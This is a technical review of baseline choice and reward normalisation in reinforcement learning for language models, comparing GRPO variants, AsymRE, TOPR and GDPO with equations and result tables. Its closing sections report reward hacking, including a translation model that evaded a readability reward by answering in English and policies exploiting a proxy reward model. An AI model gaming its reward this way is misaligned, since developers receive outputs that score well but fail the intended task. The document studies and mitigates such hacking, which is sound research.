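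Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on each of four mathematics datasets and tested them on five benchmarks. Average accuracy over all datasets and benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 3 billion | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.1 |

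The paper's headline gain of 4.5 points for the largest model is about twice the average in the table.

These gains may not come from better credit assignment. A version that weights late tokens more heavily performed about as well as the one above, which favors early tokens. Both versions make the reward's part of the gradient much larger, which makes the drift penalty relatively weaker. GRPO-λ also limits negative advantages to −0.1, so wrong responses receive very little penalty. Either change could affect accuracy by itself, and both fit the finding that GRPO-λ moved further from the starting model and trained less stably than GRPO.

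## Does the baseline matter more when responses come from an older policy?

The choice of baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when a policy trains on its own fresh responses, but it can change the policy that training produces when the responses come from an older version. In some experiments, training collapsed with the group mean as the baseline, and a slightly lower baseline prevented the collapse.

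### Why systems train on old responses

Strictly on-policy training generates a batch of responses, uses it for one update and discards it. Much of the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish. Many systems therefore split one large batch into several updates, or generate and train in parallel on separate GPUs. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, add that the reward can take minutes or hours to arrive when a model writes code or browses the web.

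Training on responses from an older policy can take much less compute. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools on competition problems. On-policy training took 420 GPU-hours and reached 26.7% on AIME 2025. Training on responses up to two updates old, with the corrections described below, took 169 GPU-hours and reached 27.8%.

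### Where the lemma fails

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy that wrote the responses and $\pi$ the current policy. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is now

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y) = -b\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. This is zero if they are identical, but generally not once the current policy has moved. As Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, subtracting a positive baseline then pushes the policy away from the sampling policy, and subtracting a negative one pulls it back.

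Multiplying each response's term by the importance weight $w = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ turns the average over $\mu$ into an average over $\pi$, so the baseline term again averages to zero. But this weight is a product of per-token probability ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such responses dominate the update.

GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. This removes the baseline term, because the current policy's probabilities for the next token always sum to 1. The term returns if a method clips the ratios or doesn't use them. Even without clipping, per-token ratios don't correct the rest of the gradient. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) show in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that the exact weight for a token also includes the ratios of all earlier tokens.

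### High and low baselines with 0/1 rewards

Without importance weights, the update maximises the average of $(r-b)\log\pi(y)$ over old responses. Each success has weight $1-b$ and each failure $-b$. A baseline of 0 simply imitates the successes, and a baseline of 1 only pushes away from the failures. If a fraction $p$ of the old responses is correct, the successes' share of the total absolute weight is

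$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,b}$$

With $p = 0.25$, this share is 75% for $b = 0.1$, 50% for $b = 0.25$ and 25% for $b = 0.5$. A baseline equal to the success rate always gives 50%.

Lowering a response's probability is less safe than raising it. Raising it has a natural limit because $\log\pi(y)$ can't exceed 0, whereas $-\log\pi(y)$ grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. In on-policy training, the downward push fades because the policy rarely samples a failure it has learned to avoid. An old batch still contains that failure, so training on it keeps pushing the probability down at full weight.

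The probability taken from failures can also go to the wrong place. Suppose each possible response has its own parameter, or logit. If $\bar r_\mu$ is the sampling policy's expected reward, the gradient for the logit of response $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\big(r(y) - b\big) + (b - \bar r_\mu)\,\pi(y)$$

The first term is zero for a response the old policy never produces. If the baseline $b$ is above $\bar r_\mu$, the second term is positive, so the response's logit rises even if the response is gibberish. Suppose the old policy produces one correct response 10% of the time and fails otherwise, and $b = 0.5$. If the current policy gives the correct response a probability of 0.1 and gives 0.3 to a gibberish response the old policy never produces, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.09 for the correct response and 0.12 for the gibberish.

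Le Roux and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they trained Llama 3 8B on old answers to grade-school problems. Rewards were 1 and −1, with no baseline and no importance weights. Accuracy first improved and then collapsed, and by the end most answers lacked the required format. (With these rewards, a baseline of 0 is above the expected reward on every prompt that the policy solves less than half the time.)

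### AsymRE: lowering the baseline by a constant

Arnal and colleagues call REINFORCE on old responses with an adjustable baseline Asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE. It uses no importance weights. They analysed a policy with one logit per response and found its limit when training continues on the same old data. For a baseline $b$ below $\bar r_\mu$, the limit is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-b) - \tau\big)}{\bar r_\mu - b}$$

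where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. As an illustration, let the old policy write one correct solution 30% of the time, a second one 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The table lists the limiting probabilities.

| Baseline | First solution | Second solution | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 0 |
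| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A higher baseline removes wrong answers faster but also reduces variety, even though both solutions earn the same reward. When the baseline is at or above $\bar r_\mu$, here 0.5, training typically converges to a policy that gives a single response. Arnal and colleagues prove that when the baseline is below $\bar r_\mu$, the limiting policy is never worse than the old one. If training repeatedly replaces the old policy with the new one, it reaches the best possible reward only if the baseline is low enough for the best responses to keep nonzero probability, but a very low baseline makes this slow.

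The language-model experiments used the group mean minus a constant $\delta$ as the baseline, so the advantage is $r_i - \bar r + \delta$. The models were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with rewards of 1 and −1 and groups of eight. The sampling policy was up to 250 updates old, although the listed learning rate was very low. Accuracy tended to rise as $\delta$ shrank towards zero, but training collapsed at $\delta = 0$, and collapsed sooner when the baseline was above the group mean. In a repeated test with Llama 8B, all seven runs with $\delta = 0$ collapsed, whereas training with $\delta = 0.1$ was stable. Few studies of baselines repeat a run seven times, so this evidence is unusually clear.

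The recommended shift is therefore 0.1 downward, equivalent to 0.05 when rewards are 0 and 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) instead attributes an upward shift of 0.01 to Arnal and colleagues, but upward is the direction in which their runs collapsed.

With this shift, groups whose responses all get the same reward also contribute to the gradient. If all eight responses are wrong, each gets an advantage of 0.1, so the policy imitates wrong answers. This follows from the KL formula above, in which lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds a pull of strength $\delta$ towards all of the old policy's responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) treats AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty for departing from old responses.

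### When a lower baseline does not help

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, directly limits how much failures affect the update. Successes keep a weight of 1, and each failure's weight is multiplied by $\min(\pi(y)/\mu(y),\, 1)$. Once a failure is ten times less likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$, it counts only a tenth as much. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper bound, so driving a failure's probability to zero cannot increase the objective without limit. In their experiments, TOPR nearly doubled Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the MATH dataset and clearly outperformed training on successes alone on grade-school problems.

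They then varied the baseline on two sets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%. In both cases, accuracy peaked when successes had about 10% to 20% of the total weight. On a 0/1 reward scale, that corresponds to baselines of about 0.3 to 0.5 for the first set and 0.8 to 0.9 for the second, well above each set's average reward. Accuracy fell markedly when the baseline was low enough to give successes more than half the weight.

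This seems to contradict AsymRE, but AsymRE needs a low baseline because nothing else in the method limits the effect of failed responses. TOPR already limits that effect, so it can learn more from failures. The mix of prompts may also partly explain TOPR's best baseline. Le Roux and colleagues used one baseline for all questions, and a higher baseline gives relatively more weight to hard questions.

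### A lower baseline as caution

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that only two kinds of update leave an optimal policy unchanged when the data come from another policy. One uses full importance weights, and the other combines a penalty for drifting from the reference policy with the right baseline.

The penalty works because of a property of the optimum. If $\beta$ is its strength, the optimal policy satisfies

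$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \text{constant}$$

for every response. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference success rate of 10%, the optimal success rate is 23.2%. The penalised reward is $1 - \log(0.232/0.1) = 0.159$ for a correct response and $0 - \log(0.768/0.9) = 0.159$ for a wrong one. Subtracting the group mean leaves zero in both cases, whichever policy wrote the responses. Cao and colleagues also show that the group-mean update is, up to a constant, gradient descent on the variance of penalised rewards within each prompt. It can therefore be read as a regression that tries to make these rewards equal, which makes sense on old data too.

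They interpret a lowered baseline as caution about responses that the old data rarely contain. A policy can do badly if it moves towards such responses because their reward was overestimated. Under their assumptions, lowering the baseline is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the most pessimistic reward estimates still compatible with the data. Their guarantee for the plain group mean requires data that cover what every candidate policy might write. Lowering the baseline removes that requirement, and the trained policy is then guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy that the data do cover.

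The theory supports a small shift. With 10,000 prompts and groups of eight, the proof's formula gives 0.004 on a 0/1 scale, less than a tenth of AsymRE's shift, though the constants in such proofs are rarely tuned for practice. The guarantee also needs the drift penalty, which AsymRE's language-model runs did not include. A weak penalty by itself isn't enough to prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues added one with $\beta = 0.001$ to a run with responses up to 12 updates old, but training still collapsed, and peak accuracy was lower.

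### The least noisy baseline for old responses

With full importance weights, the baseline again affects only the noise. The variance-minimising baseline is the same weighted mean as in on-policy training, with the squared importance weight as an extra factor. For score vectors $s_i$, Huang and colleagues derive

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|s_i\|^2\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|s_i\|^2}$$

Suppose one of eight responses has a weight of 8 and the rest have 0.5, with score vectors of equal length. If only the heavily weighted response is correct, the group mean is 0.125 and that response's factor in the update is $8 \times 0.875 = 7$. With the new baseline of 0.973, the factor is 0.21. The response no longer dominates the update, but mainly because its own reward makes up nearly the whole baseline, which biases the gradient.

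Huang and colleagues also cap the weights at 8, so the baseline term doesn't vanish exactly. They combine the baseline with a learning rate that falls when a few responses carry most of the weight. On MATH problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and responses up to 10 updates old, training with capped weights alone collapsed. The baseline and the learning-rate adjustment each improved stability and accuracy. Together they reached 71.6% accuracy in 31% fewer GPU-hours than on-policy training, which reached 72.0%. Training with the Optimal Token Baseline collapsed in this setting. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how it approximates the score vectors' length, but it also leaves out the importance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

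### Fresh responses and finite steps

Even in on-policy training, the lemma applies only to the average of a single update. Each actual update changes which responses the policy samples next, so two baselines with the same expected gradient can lead to different policies.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. It uses the natural policy gradient, which changes the sampled action's logit by $\alpha(r-b)/\pi(a)$ for step size $\alpha$. The lowest-variance baseline can fall below 0.7. Sampling the second-best action then makes it more likely, so the policy samples it more often and may settle on it permanently. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, every update makes the best action more likely, whichever action the policy samples. Chung and colleagues prove that the policy then always converges to the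 best action, despite the higher variance.

They also compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. Both give the same variance. All 15 plotted runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower baseline got stuck on a worse one. They call the behaviour under low baselines committal because the policy reinforces whatever action it samples. In a maze of four rooms, low baselines also made the policy deterministic sooner and often left it with a poor route.

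A low baseline therefore preserves variety when the data is old, because it pulls the policy towards a fixed, varied set of responses. With fresh data, it pulls the policy towards its own latest samples, so chance differences grow.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the expected reward works well as a baseline for the natural policy gradient. The gradient's variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't be the reason. Without a baseline, sampling a bad action several times in a row can shrink the probability of every other action exponentially, and the policy may never try them again. With the expected reward as the baseline, the advantage of a dominant action approaches zero as its probability approaches one. The probabilities of the other actions then fall no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ steps,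 which is slow enough for the policy to keep sampling every action. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action.

These results only partly apply to language models. The natural gradient divides by the probability of the sampled action, which would be extremely small for a long response, and the usual optimisers do nothing comparable. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove convergence to the better of two actions, although the policy can stay stuck for a long time. Their example of failure with three actions also requires an intermediate reward. If rewards are only 0 or 1, updates with any baseline strictly between them reinforce successes and penalise failures. Mei and colleagues assume that the exact expected reward is available, but a group mean is a noisy estimate, and it gives no update when all rewards in the group are equal.

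Lower variance should still not guarantee a better policy, most plausibly when rewards are graded and steps are large. The evidence from language models that the baseline matters is much stronger for responses from an older policy, where moving the baseline by a twentieth of the reward range determined whether training collapsed.

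## What goes wrong when rewards are graded, noisy or added together?

When rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones, even if the small ones are noise. It can also make a mild length penalty far stronger than the developer intended. When developers add several rewards together, the one that varies most dominates the advantages, with or without the division. Normalising each reward separately prevents this, but it amplifies the noise in every reward.

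### Small differences become large ones

Suppose three responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three responses to another earn 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to those differences, so their scale cancels. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the best response gets an advantage of 0.5 in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

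The second group may differ only because the reward model is imprecise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as the response's true quality $f_i$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$. If true quality has variance $s^2$ within the group and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, then in a large group

$$\hat A_i \approx \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}} + \frac{\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

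The first term is signal and the second is noise. The table gives the typical size of each for two prompts with the same noise level, $\tau = 0.2$.

| Prompt | True spread $s$ | Centred: signal | Centred: noise | GRPO: signal | GRPO: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses differ a lot | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Responses are nearly equal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The division leaves each prompt's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. It does harm by increasing the uninformative prompt's weight relative to the informative one about fivefold. Across both prompts, noise makes up 7% of the variance of the centred rewards and 49% of the variance of GRPO's advantages.

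By the same calculation, the division could help if a reward model used a wider range of scores on some prompts for no good reason. Its noise would be larger on those prompts too, and dividing would stop them from dominating the batch.

### Evidence from a preference reward model

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and rewards from a model of human preferences. They ran GRPO with and without the division, using three rewards: quality alone, quality multiplied by a count of unusual word sequences, and quality multiplied by a measure of how many other responses in the group differed in meaning. The table lists percentage win rates on a general chat benchmark and on creative writing, and the number of distinct responses on a novelty benchmark.

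| Reward | Chat, with → without | Writing, with → without | Distinct responses, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved results in eight of the nine comparisons. The writing scores have error margins of about ±3 to 4 points, so the individual writing gains are less certain, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. Removing the division did little to restore diversity when the reward measured only quality. The untrained model produced 5.28 distinct responses, while GRPO without the division produced only 2.28.

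On competition mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1, removing the division had little effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that an exact check adds no noise, so there is none to amplify. (The division still shifts weight towards very hard and very easy prompts.)

Some developers now turn off the division for such rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does so when training on a combination of rubric scores, a language model's overall judgement and automatic checks.

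### Low-variance prompts in agent training

Agents that act over many turns often earn graded rewards in environments with an element of chance. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied such agents and described a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the problem in front of it. They trace it to prompts whose responses earn nearly equal rewards. For centred rewards, they prove that the length of a prompt's gradient is at most

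$$\|g\| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

where $C$ depends on the score vectors. Penalties for drifting from the reference policy, and bonuses for varied output, have no such limit. On low-variance prompts they can therefore outweigh the reward, and they push in much the same way whatever the prompt. GRPO's division cancels the square root, so the reward's part of the gradient no longer shrinks on these prompts, but much of what it restores may be noise.

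To test whether low-variance prompts are useful, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each quarter separately. The success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 21.1% and 19.5% after training on the two highest-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% after training on the two lowest. The quarters probably also differ in difficulty, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

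Their remedy keeps only the highest-variance prompts that together account for a set share, such as 90%, of the batch's total reward variance. Adding this filter to GRPO raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. Two mathematics tasks improved by one to two points. The filter works best when variance differs a lot between prompts. Its benefit disappeared when 80% or more of the agent's moves were random, probably because the measured variance is $s^2+\tau^2$, which increases with luck as well as with real differences.

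In the same experiments, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips the division, averaged 55.8% over the four tasks, compared with GRPO's 67.5%. The gap came from FrozenLake, where Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%; on the other three tasks the two methods were within a point of each other. FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so successes may have been too rare for the smaller, undivided advantages to outweigh the penalties. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats response length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

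Graded rewards don't always cause trouble under group normalisation. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate desktop and web applications, using programs that scored the final state of each task between 0 and 1. They normalised advantages within groups, and their training curves rose without collapsing. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the smaller of two Qwen models improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. The scoring programs return the same score for the same final state, so there is less noise to amplify than with a preference model. *CUA-GYM* reports single runs for the largest models and no comparison without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

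### A length penalty that ignores its own coefficient

Developers often want correct answers in fewer tokens. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gives a wrong response a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of $1 - \alpha u_i$. Here $u_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the response's length relative to other correct responses to the same prompt. The coefficient $\alpha$ is meant to reflect how much the developer values brevity.

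If every response in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are

$$\hat A_i = \frac{-\alpha\,(u_i - \bar u)}{\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(u)} = -\frac{u_i - \bar u}{\mathrm{std}(u)}$$

The coefficient cancels completely, whatever the lengths are. If $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{12}$, and the shortest response gets

$$\frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

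A penalty of 0.001 therefore pushes as hard on this prompt as one of 0.4. (With eight evenly spaced responses, the shortest gets 1.53.)

Suppose instead that four of the eight responses to a prompt are correct. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the correct responses evenly spaced in $u$, the shortest correct response gets an advantage of 1.10, the longest 0.89 and each wrong one −1.00. The gap between the shortest and longest correct responses is 0.21, compared with 3.06 on the prompt where all eight are correct. With plain centring, the gap is 0.1 on both prompts.

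When the reward includes a length penalty, GRPO strongly favors shorter responses in groups where every response is correct. These groups would otherwise contribute nothing to the update, and they become more common as the policy improves. The policy can then start to stop early on harder problems too, even though those need long reasoning.

Arora and Zanette tested this by adding the division to their method, which normally uses leave-one-out baselines. Responses quickly became much shorter, and accuracy fell sharply. Without the division, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ cut its average response on the MATH dataset from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens and lost only 1% in accuracy. As intended, larger values of $\alpha$ gave shorter responses. Even without the division, the largest value, 0.4, shortened responses rapidly and reduced accuracy more, which fits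 the view that too strong a push toward short responses causes the damage.

DLER, a 2025 training recipe from Nvidia, uses the simplest length penalty: it cuts off responses at a length limit and gives the truncated ones no reward. DLER attributes the loss of accuracy under such penalties partly to biased advantage estimates, and it normalises over the batch rather than the group. Using one divisor for the whole batch preserves the effect of the penalty coefficient as long as some prompts still have both correct and wrong responses. But if nearly every response is correct, length accounts for most of the variation in the batch, and the coefficient starts to cancel out again. DLER also discards uniform groups and loosens clipping, so its results don't measure the effect of the normalisation alone.

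### The most variable reward dominates a sum

A length penalty is one case of a common practice, which is to add several rewards and treat the total as one. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how much each component influences the result. Let the total be $R = \sum_k R_k$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ within the group, and let component $k$ have standard deviation $\sigma_k$. In a large group the advantage is $(R - \mathbb{E}[R])/\sigma$, so

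$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k, \hat A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_k, R)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma}$$

If the reward components are uncorrelated, the correlation between component $k$ and the total reward is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the total's. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward then almost entirely determines the advantage.

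Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't affect a correlation, so the result is the same for plain centring, as Ichihara and colleagues also prove. Weng and colleagues put every reward component on a scale from 0 to 1 so that none dominates. This doesn't solve the problem either, because two rewards with the same range can have very different variances within a group.

This happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score. The readability score varied more than BLEURT throughout GRPO training. The table shows the results for two of the models, including their win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

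| Model and method | Win rate | Readability | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama, separate normalisation | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, untrained | 50% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina, separate normalisation | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

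The Llama model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs and 70.7% of the Dr. GRPO model's were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. After training with separate normalisation, the share was 5.6%.

Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the reward by adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language. The share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and Dr. GRPO and 0.6% with separate normalisation. The win rates were 71.5% for GRPO, 69.6% for Dr. GRPO and 74.0% for separate normalisation. Closing the loophole removed most of the difference between the methods, so separate normalisation is most useful when the developer doesn't know where the loopholes are.

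### Different combinations, one advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem for summed rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two tests. Suppose one response fails both tests. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases (using $G-1$ in the standard deviation), although passing two tests should arguably earn more credit than passing one. The paper's method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and adds the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then normalises over the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make every update larger.

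Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes these cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that in larger groups, this produces fewer distinct advantage values than GDPO. But having more distinct values isn't useful in itself, since random noise would produce even more.

One of their examples also doesn't work. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so all the totals are 1. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here. The advantages for each reward are nonzero, but the second set is exactly the negative of the first, so each response's two advantages sum to zero.

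The experiments are more persuasive. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows each method's average over five runs on a function-calling benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
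| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The variance result probably explains the failure without the division. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward and could outweigh it. In a group whose responses all earned the same correctness reward, GRPO's division would have enlarged the remaining differences in format reward, so the model still learned the format. In Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments, enlarging a small format reward this way had held back a model of the same size. Amplifying small differences can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether they reflect something the model needs to learn.

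Liu, Dong and colleagues also trained reasoning models with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. The share of its responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. With both methods, the model learned the easy length reward first and lost some accuracy.

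Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. For GRPO, this is partly because of the cancellation described above, which removes the weight's effect in groups where all answers are correct. GDPO applies the weight after normalising each reward, so the weight doesn't cancel, but GDPO responded just as weakly. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GRPO then reached 53.3% accuracy on AIME with 29.2% of responses over the limit, and GDPO reached 57.7% with 12.3% over the limit.

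Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, found a larger difference when training a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. They rewarded accuracy, coverage of a reference description and quality of language, all on continuous scales. With GDPO's normalisation, a score for correct and complete descriptions rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0. When they added the rewards before normalising, it fell to 38.0. They attribute the fall to GRPO treating all combinations of rewards with the same total alike. That is a weak explanation, because any method that maximises a sum should do so. Differences in variance between the three rewards, or the missing batch normalisation, could also have caused the fall.

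### What separate normalisation gives up

MO-GRPO and GDPO both replace the normalised total with a sum of normalised rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, and multiplying one of them by a constant changes nothing. But the method also removes differences in scale that are meaningful. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, and a style score varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A correct response with a style score of 0.485 gets $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, while a wrong one with a score of 0.515 gets $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$. The update favours the wrong response because of a difference of 0.03 in style, which could easily be noise. If the algorithm added the raw rewards first, the correct response would have a much higher advantage.

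The effective relative weight of two rewards changes from prompt to prompt, so training no longer maximises any fixed weighted sum of them. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is inappropriate when one objective matters more than another, such as safety over style, or when one reward model is less reliable. A developer can multiply the normalised rewards by weights, but fixed weights don't stop a reward from gaining influence on prompts where it barely varies.

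Giving rewards equal influence can also keep any of them from improving much. Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that favoured long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With separate normalisation, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. They regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals, but the training would not have helped a developer who wanted better answers.

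An alternative is to estimate each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and use those fixed values for every prompt. This puts the rewards on comparable scales without enlarging small differences on particular prompts. When Ichihara and colleagues tried it on translation, it also avoided reward hacking and performed only slightly worse than normalising within each group. However, it requires an extra pass over the data. They also found that the statistics differed between data sets, so training can become unstable when the prompts change.

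## Do some estimators invite more reward hacking?

The evidence conflicts. Hu and colleagues report that GRPO hacked its reward model in preference training and that REINFORCE++ did not. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO was the most resistant of three algorithms and RLOO the most vulnerable. Neither comparison isolates the advantage estimator. In a more direct test, three estimators failed almost identically on the same rewards, but combining the rewards differently prevented the failure. The hacking therefore seems to depend more on the reward than on the estimator.

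### Does a growing divergence mean hacking?

In the preference experiment, the reward model was trained on about 700,000 pairs of responses ranked by people. REINFORCE++ sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four. GRPO's reward rose quickly, and so did its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. REINFORCE++'s reward rose more steadily, with a much smaller divergence. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's curves as a sign of hacking and attribute the difference to batch normalisation.

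Reward hacking means that the measured reward rises while real quality doesn't. The only check on quality here is the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, where REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8, even though GRPO's policy had moved further from the starting model. Hu and colleagues also link hacking to longer responses, but GRPO's responses were just 3% longer than REINFORCE++'s on average (860 tokens versus 832). RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation, had the longest responses (866 tokens) and the lowest Arena-Hard score.

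Divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not whether the move was an improvement. Suppose a policy learns to give the same response $y$ every time. Its divergence from the reference policy is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If the reference policy gives $y$ a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8, whether $y$ is an excellent answer or a stock phrase that the reward model scores too highly.

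A large divergence is still a warning sign. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality, fitted a smaller reward model to its judgements, and trained policies against the smaller one. When they trained a summarisation model with Dr. GRPO, true quality peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising. The smaller model's accuracy at ranking the policy's responses dropped towards 50%, which is chance level. But accuracy was higher at every level of divergence with a different weighting of the responses, described below, so two policies can be equally far from the starting model and differ in how much they hack.

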